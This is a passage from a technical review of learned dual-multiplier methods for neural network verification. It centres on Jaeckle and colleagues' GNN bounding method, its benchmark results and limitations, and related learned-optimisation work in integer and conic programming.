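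A subproblem contributes to the loss only while

q(ρ_K) < q_SA + κ,

where q_SA is the bound from supergradient ascent and κ is a small positive margin. Once the GNN's final bound passes this limit, the subproblem's loss becomes zero and no longer affects training. Jaeckle and colleagues introduced the limit so that one subproblem with a very high bound could not dominate the rest. This is a real danger in branch and bound, because splits that contradict one another make the dual function unbounded. Without a limit, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing those bounds higher and higher, long after they had passed zero.

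Because of the limit, the loss mainly trains the GNN to match ascent in fewer iterations, and any tighter bounds are incidental. Suppose ascent ends at −0.30 on some subproblem, the best possible bound is 0.10, and κ is 0.02. Training stops using this subproblem once the GNN's final bound reaches −0.28, although a better direction could have proved the property there. Jaeckle argues that an equally good bound is enough to make the verifier faster, because the GNN runs for 100 iterations and ascent for 500.

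The loss also gives no special weight to zero, the value at which the verifier can discard a subproblem. Raising a bound from −5 to −4 reduces the loss by as much as raising one from −0.5 to 0.5. Only the second improvement lets the verifier discard the subproblem, though the first can still help because the child subproblems inherit the multipliers. Jaeckle suggests a related idea for future work, a "lazy" verifier that computes bounds only for subproblems it has a good chance of discarding and immediately splits the others.

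### Collecting the subproblems

The training subproblems should resemble those the GNN will be used on, which depend on the GNN itself. The verifier uses the GNN's bounds to decide which subproblems to discard and which to split, and it starts the child subproblems from the GNN's final multipliers. A GNN trained only on subproblems from supergradient ascent would start each one from multipliers produced by ascent rather than by the GNN.

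Jaeckle and colleagues deal with this by alternating between collecting data and training:

1. Run branch and bound on the training properties, using supergradient ascent with Adam for the bounds. For each subproblem, record the intermediate bounds and the parent's multipliers.
2. Train a first GNN on a sample of these subproblems.
3. Run branch and bound on the same properties again, with the GNN computing the bounds, and add the new subproblems to the data.
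4. Continue training the GNN on the larger collection, then return to line 3.

The thesis is inconsistent about the number of rounds. According to one sentence, the researchers repeated the process three more times after training the second GNN, which would make five rounds, but the rest of the description refers to three.

The 100 training properties are all on the Base network and all easy, meaning that a branch-and-bound verifier using Gurobi settles each in less than 800 seconds. Each round uses 10,000 subproblems, the same number from each property, so that the properties with the largest search trees do not dominate the training data. The subproblems also come from different stages of the search, because those near the top of the tree have few splits and many ambiguous units, while those further down have more splits and often start from better multipliers.

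Each round trains the GNN with Adam for 50 epochs, or 50 million GNN iterations. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and drops by a factor of ten whenever the loss does not improve for two epochs in a row. The whole process, including the branch-and-bound runs, took 72 hours.

Using easy properties on a small network reduces this computation, but it also makes the training data narrow. The GNN never trains on a hard property, a wider or deeper network, or a network trained by another method. Experiments are needed to test whether its directions still work in such cases, because neither the shared-structure argument nor the expressiveness proof establishes that they do.

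### When the direction is poor

A bad direction cannot produce a false proof, because the GNN only sets the multipliers and any multipliers give a valid bound. A model that predicted the bound itself could produce a false proof by predicting a number that was too high.

Steps along the GNN's directions are not guaranteed to converge, because even a very short one may move the multipliers away from the maximum, whereas a short enough supergradient step moves them closer. Jaeckle and colleagues acknowledge that on a few subproblems the GNN may diverge and return a worse bound than the parent's.

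They therefore added a fail-safe. After the GNN finishes, the verifier compares the new bound with the parent's. If the bound has not risen by at least a fixed threshold (0.05 on Base and 0.1 on the two larger networks), the verifier moves the subproblem to a second list and bounds it with supergradient ascent instead. They assumed the GNN would probably do badly on the subproblem's descendants too, so the verifier also uses ascent for all of them.

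The test cannot distinguish a poor direction from a split that gains little. Suppose the parent's bound is −0.40 and the best possible bound for the child is −0.37. The gain is at most 0.03, so with a threshold of 0.05 the child fails the test even if the GNN finds the exact optimum. The verifier then spends up to 500 iterations of ascent on a bound that cannot improve, and never uses the GNN again in that part of the tree. This is more likely deep in the tree, where splits tend to gain less. The threshold is also absolute, so if the network's output were multiplied by ten, a rise of 0.005 on the old scale would pass.

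As a simpler safeguard, the verifier could also store the best bound from each GNN run, as it can in ordinary ascent. Divergence would then waste time but could not leave the bound below its starting value. The verifier could switch to supergradient ascent only when the GNN's bound falls or oscillates, since these are clearer signs of a poor direction than a small gain.

Because of the fail-safe, the complete verifier uses both the GNN and supergradient ascent. Its running time depends on how many subproblems each handles and on the quality of the learned directions.

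## Judging the gains reported for the learned direction

Jaeckle and colleagues tested their GNN inside a complete verifier. They ran branch and bound on the same properties with the GNN and with supergradient ascent, allowing one hour per property. Both versions used the same hand-designed rule for choosing which ReLU to split. The GNN took 100 steps on each subproblem, and supergradient ascent took 500 with Adam.

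The properties come from *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019). For each image, Lu and Kumar used binary search to find the largest perturbation at which BaBSR, a branch-and-bound verifier that computes its bounds with Gurobi, could prove the property. They also kept a few properties on which BaBSR ran out of time. On the Base network, a property counts as easy if BaBSR settles it within 800 seconds, medium if it needs up to 2,400 seconds, and hard if it needs longer. The table gives mean times, with the share of timeouts in brackets. The last column shows results when a second GNN is added to choose the splits.

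| Properties | Supergradient ascent | Learned direction | Learned direction and learned splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, all 1,666 | 277 s (4.5%) | 220 s (2.9%) | 131 s (1.5%) |
| Base, 467 easy | 57 s (0.2%) | 47 s (0%) | 37 s (0.2%) |
| Base, 773 medium | 83 s (0%) | 79 s (0%) | 58 s (0%) |
| Base, 426 hard | 873 s (17.4%) | 666 s (11.5%) | 367 s (5.7%) |
| Wide, 300 | 624 s (12.9%) | 514 s (10.2%) | 269 s (5.0%) |
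| Deep, 250 | 242 s (4.0%) | 215 s (2.8%) | 76 s (0.4%) |

The learned direction reduced the mean time by 21% on Base, 18% on Wide and 11% on Deep, and it reduced timeouts on all three networks. On the hard Base properties, the mean time fell by 24% and the number of timeouts by about a third. On the medium properties the saving was less than 5%. (Jaeckle puts it at over 15% in his text, which does not match his own table.)

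Jaeckle also reports savings of more than 80% on Wide and 90% on Deep compared with two verifiers built on Gurobi. Almost all of that comes from replacing Gurobi with a method that runs on a GPU. Ordinary supergradient ascent saves 79% on Wide and 92% on Deep compared with BaBSR, so a fair test compares the learned direction with ascent.

### Where the time is saved

The hard properties account for about 92% of the time saved on Base. The GNN's advantage is small on the easy and medium properties, which make up three quarters of the set. Ascent timed out on one easy property, and this timeout alone may explain most of the difference in the easy row. Without that property, the GNN was between 5% and 9% faster on the easy and medium properties together, depending on how long the GNN took to solve the excluded property.

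The averages are also harder to interpret because each timeout again counts as 3,600 seconds. The percentages correspond to 75 timeouts for ascent and 49 for the GNN on Base, 39 and 31 on Wide, and 10 and 7 on Deep. On Deep, the GNN took about 6,800 fewer seconds than ascent over all 250 properties. Solving three more properties in about 1,300 seconds each, and matching ascent on the others, would be enough to produce that difference. A difference of three timeouts could easily be due to chance, but the difference of 26 on Base is unlikely to be, even if the two methods timed out on entirely different properties.

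The mean times count each unsolved property as one hour, the time limit, however long it would have taken to solve. This probably understates the GNN's advantage over ascent, which left more properties unsolved, but it can favour the GNN in other comparisons. On the 100 Base properties of the OVAL benchmark, Jaeckle reports a mean of 758 seconds for the GNN and 806 for ERAN, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, and describes the GNN as significantly faster. But the GNN timed out on 17 of these properties and ERAN on only 5. With a two-hour limit, the GNN's mean could rise by as much as 612 seconds, and ERAN's by at most 180. ERAN also ran on 14 CPU cores without a GPU.

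### Tighter bounds, but no faster

Jaeckle expected the GNN to save time on each subproblem because it takes a fifth as many steps as ascent, but the 2021 results do not support this. The mean time divided by the mean number of subproblems is about 34 milliseconds with the GNN and 32 with ascent on Base, and about 97 and 70 on Wide. If bounding took most of the time and few subproblems needed the fail-safe, a GNN step took roughly five to seven times as long as an ascent step.

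The GNN verifier was faster overall because it bounded fewer subproblems, about a quarter fewer on Base and two fifths fewer on Wide. Both verifiers used the same splitting rule and the same method for intermediate bounds, so only tighter lower bounds could have shrunk the search tree. The learned direction therefore seems to have produced tighter bounds than 500 steps of ascent, in about the same time on Base and somewhat more time on Wide.

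However, the subproblem count on Wide exaggerates the improvement, because a slower method gets through fewer subproblems before it times out. At 97 milliseconds per subproblem instead of 70, this alone would reduce the count by 28% on a property that neither method solves. Timeouts took up more than 70% of the total time on Wide with either method, so the effect is not negligible. Still, the GNN verifier solved more properties even though it handled fewer subproblems per second, which would be hard to explain without tighter bounds.

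Some of the tighter bounds may also come from the fail-safe, because a subproblem that falls back on ascent can receive up to 600 steps in total. Jaeckle does not report how often this happened. If it happened often, part of the improvement came from extra computation rather than better directions, and a GNN step takes less time than estimated above.

The way the verifier stored subproblems may have favoured the GNN on the larger networks. On Base, it kept all open subproblems in memory, but on Wide and Deep it wrote them to files to save memory. This adds time to every subproblem under either method, so the method that creates more subproblems loses more time.

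### Transfer to unseen networks

Jaeckle and colleagues trained the GNN only on easy properties on Base, then applied it to Wide and Deep without further training. It still saved time on Wide, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the weights of one network. The evidence from Deep is weaker because the two methods differ by only a few timeouts.

The three networks are closely related. All classify CIFAR-10 images, were trained with the same robust training algorithm, and have 100 units in their last hidden layer. Wide has twice as many channels in its convolutional layers as Base, while Deep has two extra convolutional layers. The transfer results therefore cover changes in width and depth, but not in dataset, training method or type of architecture. They were also obtained with the fail-safe, which limits the damage when the GNN's directions work poorly on a network.

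Jaeckle also tested whether the gains depend on the individually chosen perturbation sizes. He used the same perturbation size for 100 properties on Base, and tested sizes of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25. The learned verifier did better than ascent at each size. But the plot shows the version that also learns its splits, so this test does not isolate the effect of the learned direction.

### Adding a learned splitting rule

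Strong branching tries candidate splits and picks the one that improves the bounds most, but it takes too long to run at every subproblem, so Lu and Kumar designed the splitting GNN to imitate it. Jaeckle and colleagues trained a new version of the splitting GNN, using their bounding GNN to compute the lower bounds during training.

Adding the learned splitting rule reduced the mean time by a further 40% on Base, 48% on Wide and 65% on Deep. On every network, this saving was much larger than the one from the learned direction. On the hard Base properties, using both GNNs led to about a third as many timeouts as using ascent with the hand-designed rule.

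The experiment does not include learned splits with plain supergradient ascent, which would separate the effect of the learned splits from that of the learned direction. The tables include a verifier with learned splits alone, but it computes its bounds with Gurobi and is slower than plain supergradient ascent on all three networks. It is therefore unclear how much of the combined verifier's speed depends on the learned direction.

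### Paying back the training time

On Base the GNN saved 57.6 seconds per property compared with ascent, so its 72 hours of training pay for themselves after

72 × 3,600 / 57.6 = 4,500 properties.

The Base test set has 1,666 properties. Savings over the full test sets of all three networks total about 38 hours, just over half the training time.

The number of properties needed to make up for the training time depends heavily on how hard they are. Based on the savings measured on Base properties, it is about 1,250 for hard ones and about 68,000 for medium ones. The calculation assumes that training and verification run on the same hardware, and it gives no extra value to solving a property that ascent cannot solve within an hour. For someone who needs that proof, the training may be worthwhile much sooner.

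Jaeckle argues that most users verify a network repeatedly, so the one-time training time matters less with each run. This is reasonable if the same GNN keeps working. But a user who has to retrain it for a new dataset or another relaxation must offset the training time again, whereas a better step-size schedule or splitting heuristic needs no training.

### Comparisons that are missing

The experiment does not compare the GNN with the proximal solver. When Bunel and colleagues tested the proximal solver and ascent on these properties, the proximal solver was only 1% to 3% faster, so the GNN would probably have beaten it too on Base. The outcome is less certain on the larger networks, where the proximal solver had an advantage of about 10% over ascent in the OVAL benchmark.

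A differently tuned ascent might also have been a harder baseline. Jaeckle used a validation set to choose 500 steps and a step size of 10⁻⁴, but the settings of De Palma and colleagues let a multiplier move almost twice as far in a third of the iterations. Jaeckle's ascent was still a reasonable baseline, with mean times 26% to 38% lower than those Bunel and colleagues had reported for ascent on the same properties, though the hardware and implementation may account for some of the difference.

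The most important omission is a method that optimises the slopes of linear bounds, such as α-CROWN or β-CROWN. Wang and colleagues released β-CROWN in March 2021, four months before the GNN paper appeared, and α-CROWN is older. Jaeckle's 2022 thesis includes neither in its comparison.

The conflicting batch sizes for ascent also affect its comparison with the GNN. If ascent used the larger ones, it had an advantage over the GNN, which ran with 200 subproblems according to the same passage and might do better with equal batch sizes. If both methods used 300, the times per subproblem are directly comparable, but ascent did not use all the parallelism available to it.

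All the published evidence on the learned direction consists of verification times and results, which also depend on splitting, batching and the fail-safe. A plot of the dual bound against time on a fixed set of subproblems would be more informative. It should compare tuned ascent, the proximal solver, α-CROWN and the GNN without its fail-safe, all with the same intermediate bounds, and mark the exact optimum of the triangle relaxation. It would show whether the learned steps are better, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the GNN is ahead early in the run or only at the end.

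### Rival results on the OVAL benchmark

The table compares mean times and timeouts from several papers, all of which report results on the 100 OVAL properties per network with a one-hour limit. FSB (filtered smart branching) is the improved hand-designed splitting rule of De Palma and colleagues. Their complete verifier, BaDNB, combines FSB with the proximal solver, an iteration count that adapts during the search, and better intermediate bounds that it computes once, before any splits.

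| Bounds | Splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | BaBSR | 758 s (17%) | 600 s (10%) | 285 s (4%) | One GPU, four CPUs |
| Supergradient, 160 steps | BaBSR | 776 s (19%) | 562 s (12%) | 229 s (3%) | Titan Xp GPU |
| Proximal | BaBSR | 809 s (20%) | 499 s (10%) | 207 s (3%) | Titan Xp GPU |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) | GPU |
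| Learned direction | Learned | 480 s (8%) | 317 s (6%) | 91 s (0%) | One GPU, four CPUs |
| Proximal | Learned | 634 s (14%) | 275 s (6%) | 88 s (1%) | Titan Xp GPU |
| Proximal, in BaDNB | FSB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) | Titan Xp GPU |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) | GPU |

Small differences between papers mean little because the hardware and implementations differ. The timeout percentages also suggest that Jaeckle's results for Wide cover 98 properties instead of 100.

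With the BaBSR splitting rule, the learned direction was 2% faster than De Palma and colleagues' ascent on Base, but 7% slower on Wide and 25% slower on Deep. The advantage that Jaeckle measured over his own ascent therefore does not appear here. Either a slower GPU or a stronger baseline could explain the reversal. Results for Jaeckle's own ascent on this subset would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but he does not report them.

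The rows with learned splits can roughly substitute for the missing combination. De Palma and colleagues retrained Lu and Kumar's GNN to work with the proximal solver. The verifier with two GNNs was 24% faster than their verifier on Base, but 15% slower on Wide and 3% slower on Deep. Again, the learned direction has no consistent advantage over a hand-designed solver, at least in this comparison across different machines.

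Learned splits do not have a clear advantage either. De Palma and colleagues ran FSB and the learned rule with the same proximal solver on the same GPU. FSB, which needs no training, was faster by 14% on Base, 10% on Wide and 63% on Deep. The complete BaDNB verifier was 1.6 times as fast as the verifier with two GNNs on Base, 1.9 times on Wide and almost 9 times on Deep.

The difference in speed between β-CROWN and the learned direction is far too large to attribute to a faster GPU alone. With the same BaBSR splitting rule, β-CROWN was 3.4 times as fast on Base, 5 times on Wide and 47 times on Deep. On Base it bounded an average of about 510,000 subproblems per property, or one every 0.44 milliseconds, while the GNN verifier took about 34 milliseconds per subproblem in the main experiment. Part of β-CROWN's speed comes from reusing most intermediate bounds after a split, which a GNN verifier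 could also do. Even so, to compete, a learned direction that takes this long per subproblem would need bounds tight enough to eliminate most of the search tree.

Jaeckle suggests several possible improvements, including newer GNN architectures, different ways to compute the intermediate bounds, and a relaxation tighter than the triangle. A tighter relaxation could suit a learned direction better, because its extra constraints slow each hand-designed step too, and because it raises the highest bound any direction can reach.

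### Use since publication

The first sign that the learned direction would not spread came from the research group behind it. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists De Palma, Jaeckle and Kumar as the team for the OVAL verifier. Their entry computed bounds with β-CROWN and the active-set solver and chose splits with FSB, and the tool's description does not mention the learned direction. Teams submitted their tools at the end of June 2021, about a month before the GNN paper appeared.

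The competition may have been a poor setting for the GNN. The OVAL team competed on eight benchmarks, including small control networks and MNIST classifiers, which differ much more from Base than Wide and Deep do. A GNN trained only on Base might have needed retraining for some of them, while β-CROWN works on a new network without training.

The following year's competition report, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), cites the GNN paper, but this does not show that any tool used the method. No independent replication seems to have followed, even after the bounding method appeared separately in *Neural Lower Bounds for Verification*. The two leading verifiers of 2025 both optimise slopes instead.

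## Other ways to learn the multipliers

Jaeckle and colleagues' GNN learns an update rule, which the verifier applies 100 times to each subproblem. A model could instead predict good multipliers in one pass, or predict a starting point for ordinary ascent. Weak duality keeps the bound valid with all three approaches, so the choice affects only speed and tightness.

One-shot prediction takes the least time, but any error in the prediction stays in the bound. With a learned start, ascent can correct the errors. The worst-case limit on the number of ascent steps is proportional to the square of the distance from the start to the best multipliers, so a prediction that halves this distance divides the limit by four. A learned update can use the results of earlier steps, but the model has to run at every step.

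The model can learn either by imitating the optimal multipliers of problems that a solver has solved, or by maximising the dual bound directly. Imitation needs a collection of solved problems, and a squared-error loss treats errors of the same size alike, even when one loosens the bound more than another. In the toy network, the best multipliers are (−0.5, 0.5), which give the maximum bound of −0.5. The predictions (−0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.4) have the same squared error, but the first gives a bound of −0.6 and the second −0.8, which is three times as far below the maximum.

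Training on the bound takes this difference into account. By the chain rule, the derivative of the bound with respect to a model parameter θ is

(z_B − z_A)·∂ρ/∂θ,

so training is supergradient ascent on the model's parameters, which many problems share. The main methods below all train on the bound.

### Learned verifiers

*Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) introduced one-shot prediction to verification three years before the GNN. The goal was to train classifiers that are easy to verify, which requires a bound for every training image at every pass. Running an ascent each time would take too long.

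Their method trains two networks together. The predictor classifies images. The verifier receives the predictor's activations on an unperturbed image, along with the correct label, and outputs the multipliers for a Lagrangian relaxation like the one described earlier. The loss adds the usual classification error to a term that grows with the dual bound on the largest possible violation. Minimising it teaches the verifier to find better multipliers and makes the predictor easier to verify. (The paper prints the second term as log(1 + ζ), where ζ is the dual bound. This is undefined when ζ is −1 or less, so the intended term was probably log(1 + e^ζ).)

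The researchers compared three verifiers. The constant verifier always outputs zeros, which gives interval bounds. The direct verifier has a separate small network for each layer, whose only inputs are that layer's activations and the label.

The backward–forward verifier imitates dynamic programming. Each term of the dual function involves the multipliers of one layer or of two adjacent layers, so in principle a backward pass could work out how good a bound the later layers allow for each choice of the current layer's multipliers. A forward pass would then pick the best multipliers layer by layer. The functions that the backward pass would need may have no closed form, so small trained networks G and E replace the two calculations:

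m_k = G_k(m_{k+1}, x_{k+1}),  λ_k = E_k(λ_{k−1}, m_k),

where x_{k+1} holds the activations and m_k is the message that the backward pass leaves at layer k.

The table gives each classifier's error rate under attack, followed by the proved upper limit on its error rate. For this comparison, the researchers put all the weight in the loss on the dual bound.

| Dataset | Constant (interval bounds) | Direct | Backward–forward |
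|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.08% / 5.00% | 2.87% / 4.44% | 3.07% / 4.72% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 38.03% / 45.92% | 35.98% / 42.93% | 33.14% / 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.32% / 72.21% | 67.68% / 70.79% | 68.05% / 71.36% |

Jaeckle and colleagues object that such methods beat interval bounds, a fairly weak baseline, by only a small margin. The best learned verifier lowered the proved limit by 0.6 percentage points on MNIST, 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on SVHN, so the criticism is fair at least for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

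Even these margins probably overstate how much the multipliers improved, because a separate classifier was trained with each verifier. On SVHN, the backward–forward verifier lowered the error under attack by 4.9 points, more than it lowered the proved limit, so its advantage there seems to come from a more robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the proved limit and the error under attack was slightly wider with both learned verifiers than with interval bounds.

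However, the learned multipliers could improve only slightly on interval bounds in this setting. Training a classifier with a verifier makes the classifier easier for that verifier to verify, and Bunel, Hinder and colleagues later found that interval bounds are already close to the relaxation's optimum on networks trained to make those bounds tight. Training a verifier for a fixed classifier would be a better test of one-shot prediction.

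The method worked well for training robust classifiers. On MNIST, it matched the proved error of Kolter and Wong's training method in 6 minutes instead of 5 hours, though on a somewhat faster GPU. But the verifier doesn't receive the classifier's weights, and its output layers fit only one architecture, so unlike the GNN, it cannot transfer to other networks.

### Correcting a hand-made start

Operations researchers face the same mathematical task with integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. They put multipliers on the constraints that link otherwise separate parts of a problem. In *Predicting Lagrangian Multipliers for Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Demelas, Le Roux and colleagues (2023) trained a GNN to predict these multipliers for designing transport networks and assigning items to bins of limited capacity.

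The method first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program, whose dual solution provides a starting multiplier for each linking constraint. The GNN then predicts a correction to each starting multiplier, using a graph with a node for each variable and each constraint. The GNN's output is partly random, so the method draws five sets of corrections and keeps the set that gives the best bound.

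On four sets of network-design problems, the starting multipliers left average gaps of 13% to 22% to the best Lagrangian bound, and the corrections reduced these to between 2% and 5%. The assignment problems started with smaller gaps, which fell from 0.79% to 0.55% and from 0.27% to 0.15%. On larger network-design problems than it had trained on, one model reduced the gaps from 28% and 30% to 6.5% and 7.6%.

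Much of this accuracy depends on starting from the linear program's solution. When the researchers withheld that solution from the GNN, the gap on the easiest network-design problems rose from 2.1% to 20.3%. Averaging the multipliers of similar training problems, a crude form of imitation, left a gap of 38.8%.

The predictions also worked as starting points for a bundle solver (described below). At the loosest of four tolerances, the solver took an average of 34.3 seconds when started from zero multipliers, 31.7 from the linear program's multipliers and 16.1 from the GNN's. At the tightest tolerance, the times were 105, 101 and 63 seconds, so the GNN's saving over starting from zero fell from 53% to 40%. A verifier that stops early would get the larger saving.

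For verification, this design would need to replace the dual solution in its input, perhaps with multipliers from bound propagation. The dual solution of the triangle relaxation already contains the best multipliers for the decomposition, so computing it would solve the problem before the GNN ran.

### Predicting once or at every subproblem

The closest parallel to the verification task is in constraint programming, a family of search methods for combinatorial problems. In *Learning Valid Dual Bounds in Constraint Programming*, Bessa, Dabert and colleagues (2024) used Lagrangian decomposition inside branch and bound, with one copy of the variables for each constraint. They trained a GNN to predict the multipliers, using the bound as the training objective, and tested several ways of using its predictions on knapsack and shift-scheduling problems. Each set has 50 problems with a two-hour limit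 per problem, and the means cover only solved problems.

| Method | Knapsack, 50 items: mean time | Knapsack, 100 items: solved | Knapsack, 100 items: mean subproblems | Hardest scheduling set: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgradient steps only | 158 s | 41 | 4,100 | 13 |
| Prediction at every subproblem, no steps | 36 s | 25 | 146,000 | 20 |
| Prediction at every subproblem, then steps | 40 s | 29 | 33,000 | 17 |
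| Prediction for the original problem, then steps | 83 s | 49 | 2,100 | 13 |

One-shot prediction gave looser bounds, which made the search tree larger. It was still faster with 50 items because each subproblem took so little time, but with 100 items the tree grew too large. Predicting once, for the original problem, and then running subgradient steps solved almost all the larger problems. Predicting again at every subproblem before running the steps did much worse, probably because each new prediction replaced multipliers that the steps had already improved at the parent subproblem.

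On the scheduling problems, one-shot prediction solved the most in the hardest set, but no learned method solved more than plain subgradient steps did in the two easier sets. On 30 standard knapsack problems from another source, the learned methods did worse than the baseline until Bessa and colleagues trained the model for two more hours on similar problems. A learned start then reduced the mean time from 153 to 117 seconds. One-shot prediction was fastest on 25 of the 30 problems but timed out on four.

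Skipping steps also saves more time here than it would in verification. Each step on a knapsack problem runs a dynamic program for every constraint, whereas an ascent step in verification takes about as long as one forward and one backward pass. Subgradient steps alone took about 600 iterations to improve on the learned bound on the hardest knapsack problems, and about 40 on the hardest scheduling problems. If one pass of a verification GNN takes as long as five to seven ascent steps, judging by Jaeckle's timings, a prediction that replaced 40 steps would still save time.

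### Multipliers that must satisfy constraints

Unlike the decomposition, many duals restrict the values their multipliers can take, and a neural network's raw output would rarely meet these restrictions exactly. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024) solve this problem for conic problems, which include linear and semidefinite programs, in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*.

Their network predicts only some of the multipliers. A projection then moves them into the permitted set, and a formula computes the best values for the rest. Take the problem of minimising c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and l ≤ x ≤ u. The network predicts multipliers y ≥ 0 for the first constraint, and the formula for the others gives the bound

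b·y + min over l ≤ x ≤ u of (c − Aᵀy)·x.

This dual function keeps the limits on x in the inner minimisation. The decomposition improves on the older verification dual in the same way.

On relaxed knapsack problems, the average gap to the optimum was between 0.07% and 1.93%, compared with 20% to 275% for DC3, a general method for learning under constraints. On nonlinear production-planning problems, where the network had to predict only one multiplier, the average gap was at most about 1%, but the worst gap was 21.7%.

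The paper reports that the method is about 1,000 times as fast as commercial solvers. But the method ran on a GPU and the solvers on a single CPU core, so much of the difference may come from hardware, as in the verification experiments that used Gurobi. The knapsack problems also had at most 30 multipliers to predict, compared with 6,244 on the Wide network. On problems with 100 variables, the gap grew from 0.36% to 1.93% as the number of multipliers rose from 5 to 30. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck used a separate fully connected network for each problem size, and suggest that GNNs could handle any size.

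### Bundle methods

Ordinary supergradient ascent forgets each supergradient after using it, and Adam keeps only running averages. A bundle method stores past supergradients and uses them to build a model of the dual function. Each supergradient g_i, computed at multipliers ρ_i, defines a linear function that never goes below q, so the lowest of these functions,

m(ρ) = min over i of [q(ρ_i) + g_i·(ρ − ρ_i)],

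is a piecewise linear function that also never goes below q. The method then takes a proximal step on this model from a centre, which is usually the best point so far. If the true bound rises by at least a fixed fraction of what the model predicted, the centre moves to the new point (a serious step). Otherwise the centre stays where it is (a null step), but the new supergradient makes the model more accurate.

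On the toy network with η = 2, the method starts at (0, 0) with the supergradient (−1, 0). The first step goes to (−0.5, 0), where the bound falls to −1.5, so the centre doesn't move. But the method now also has the supergradient (1, 2). The best step for the improved model follows (−0.5, 0.5), the average of the two supergradients with weights 3/4 and 1/4. This is the smallest-norm supergradient, which the zigzagging ascent followed only on average over many small steps. Two steps in this direction, each half as long as the supergradient, reach the maximum.

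On a real network, the method has to solve a small quadratic program at every iteration to find the weights. It also needs more memory. Twenty stored supergradients take about 0.5 MB per subproblem on the Wide network, which would reduce the batch size.

*Bundle Network* (Demelas, Frangioni and colleagues, 2025) replaces the quadratic program with a trained model. At each iteration, a recurrent network takes a summary of the run, including the latest bound and step size, and outputs a new step size and two vectors, a key and a query. The model stores the key with the new supergradient. The ascent direction is always a weighted average of the stored supergradients, with weights determined by the inner products between the query and their keys, whereas the verification GNN can output any direction.

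Training runs the method for ten iterations and differentiates through them. The learned version moves its centre to a weighted average of the old centre and the new point, because an ordinary bundle method's choice between moving the centre and leaving it gives no useful derivative.

On the same two kinds of integer program as in the 2023 paper, the learned method often reached smaller gaps than Adam, plain subgradient steps and classical bundle methods after the same number of iterations. It also kept working well beyond the ten iterations used in training. The result is more convincing because the researchers tuned the baselines on the test problems themselves. Measured in time, however, the learned method was slower at the start of the run, when progress matters most in verification. Models trained on assignment problems sometimes worked on small network-design problems, but no model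 trained on network-design problems worked well on assignment problems.

Another option is to learn the settings of an existing solver. *DOGE-Train* (2022) learns the starting multipliers and the update parameters for a GPU solver that improves one block of multipliers at a time.

### Safeguards

Learned updates may fail to converge, so several papers combine them with a classical method. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the learned update unless it would do badly, in which case it takes a classical step instead. This guarantees convergence on convex problems for which gradient or proximal steps are available. The fail-safe of Jaeckle and colleagues is coarser because it checks the bound only once, after all 100 steps.

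Not every safeguard suits a dual function. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) falls back on gradient descent, and its proof assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss. The dual function has kinks and linear pieces, so the proof does not apply. A supergradient step can also lower the bound, as the first one in the toy network did, from −1 to −1.5. A safeguard that accepted any learned step with a better result than the supergradient step would therefore have accepted one that lowered the bound to −1.4.

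An exact proximal step would be a safer fallback because it never lowers the bound, although an approximate step can. A simpler safeguard is to spend half of the time on ordinary ascent, run separately from the learned steps, and return the better of the two bounds. The worst-case guarantee for ascent then still holds, but with half as many steps. Learned starting points don't need this safeguard, because ascent with suitable step sizes converges from any starting point.

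*Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) learns only the step sizes, some of which are much longer than classical theory allows. If one iteration worsens the objective by more than a set factor, the method switches to a safe step size for the rest of the run. This check adds almost no computation, but for a dual function the factor would have to be large, since a useful step can temporarily lower the bound.

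*Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) uses sample problems to derive statistical guarantees on how well an optimiser will do on new ones. This would be harder to apply inside branch and bound, where the optimiser's bounds determine which subproblems come next.

### Recent work on verifiers

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a model to output multipliers, slopes or starting points for a neural network verifier, though one may exist under another description. Recent research on learning for verifiers is more often about the search. *Learning to Split* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning and demonstrations to train a splitting rule.

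Verifiers can also reuse earlier results without a trained model. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, start an integer programming solver from the search tree and cutting planes of a related problem. If only the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints change, the old dual solutions still give valid bounds. Warm-starting reduced running time in most cases and let the solver settle some problems that it could not settle from scratch within the time limit. The researchers chose an open-source solver for its warm-start support and do not present it as a state-of-the-art verifier, so the benefit for a tool such as α,β-CROWN is unknown.

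α-CROWN still starts its slopes from CROWN's fixed rule and optimises them separately for each problem, as LeCates and Wu describe. Slopes would be a convenient target for a learned start, because their range is the same for every network. But with only 20 iterations per bound in β-CROWN, even a model that replaced all of them would have to run in less time than they take.
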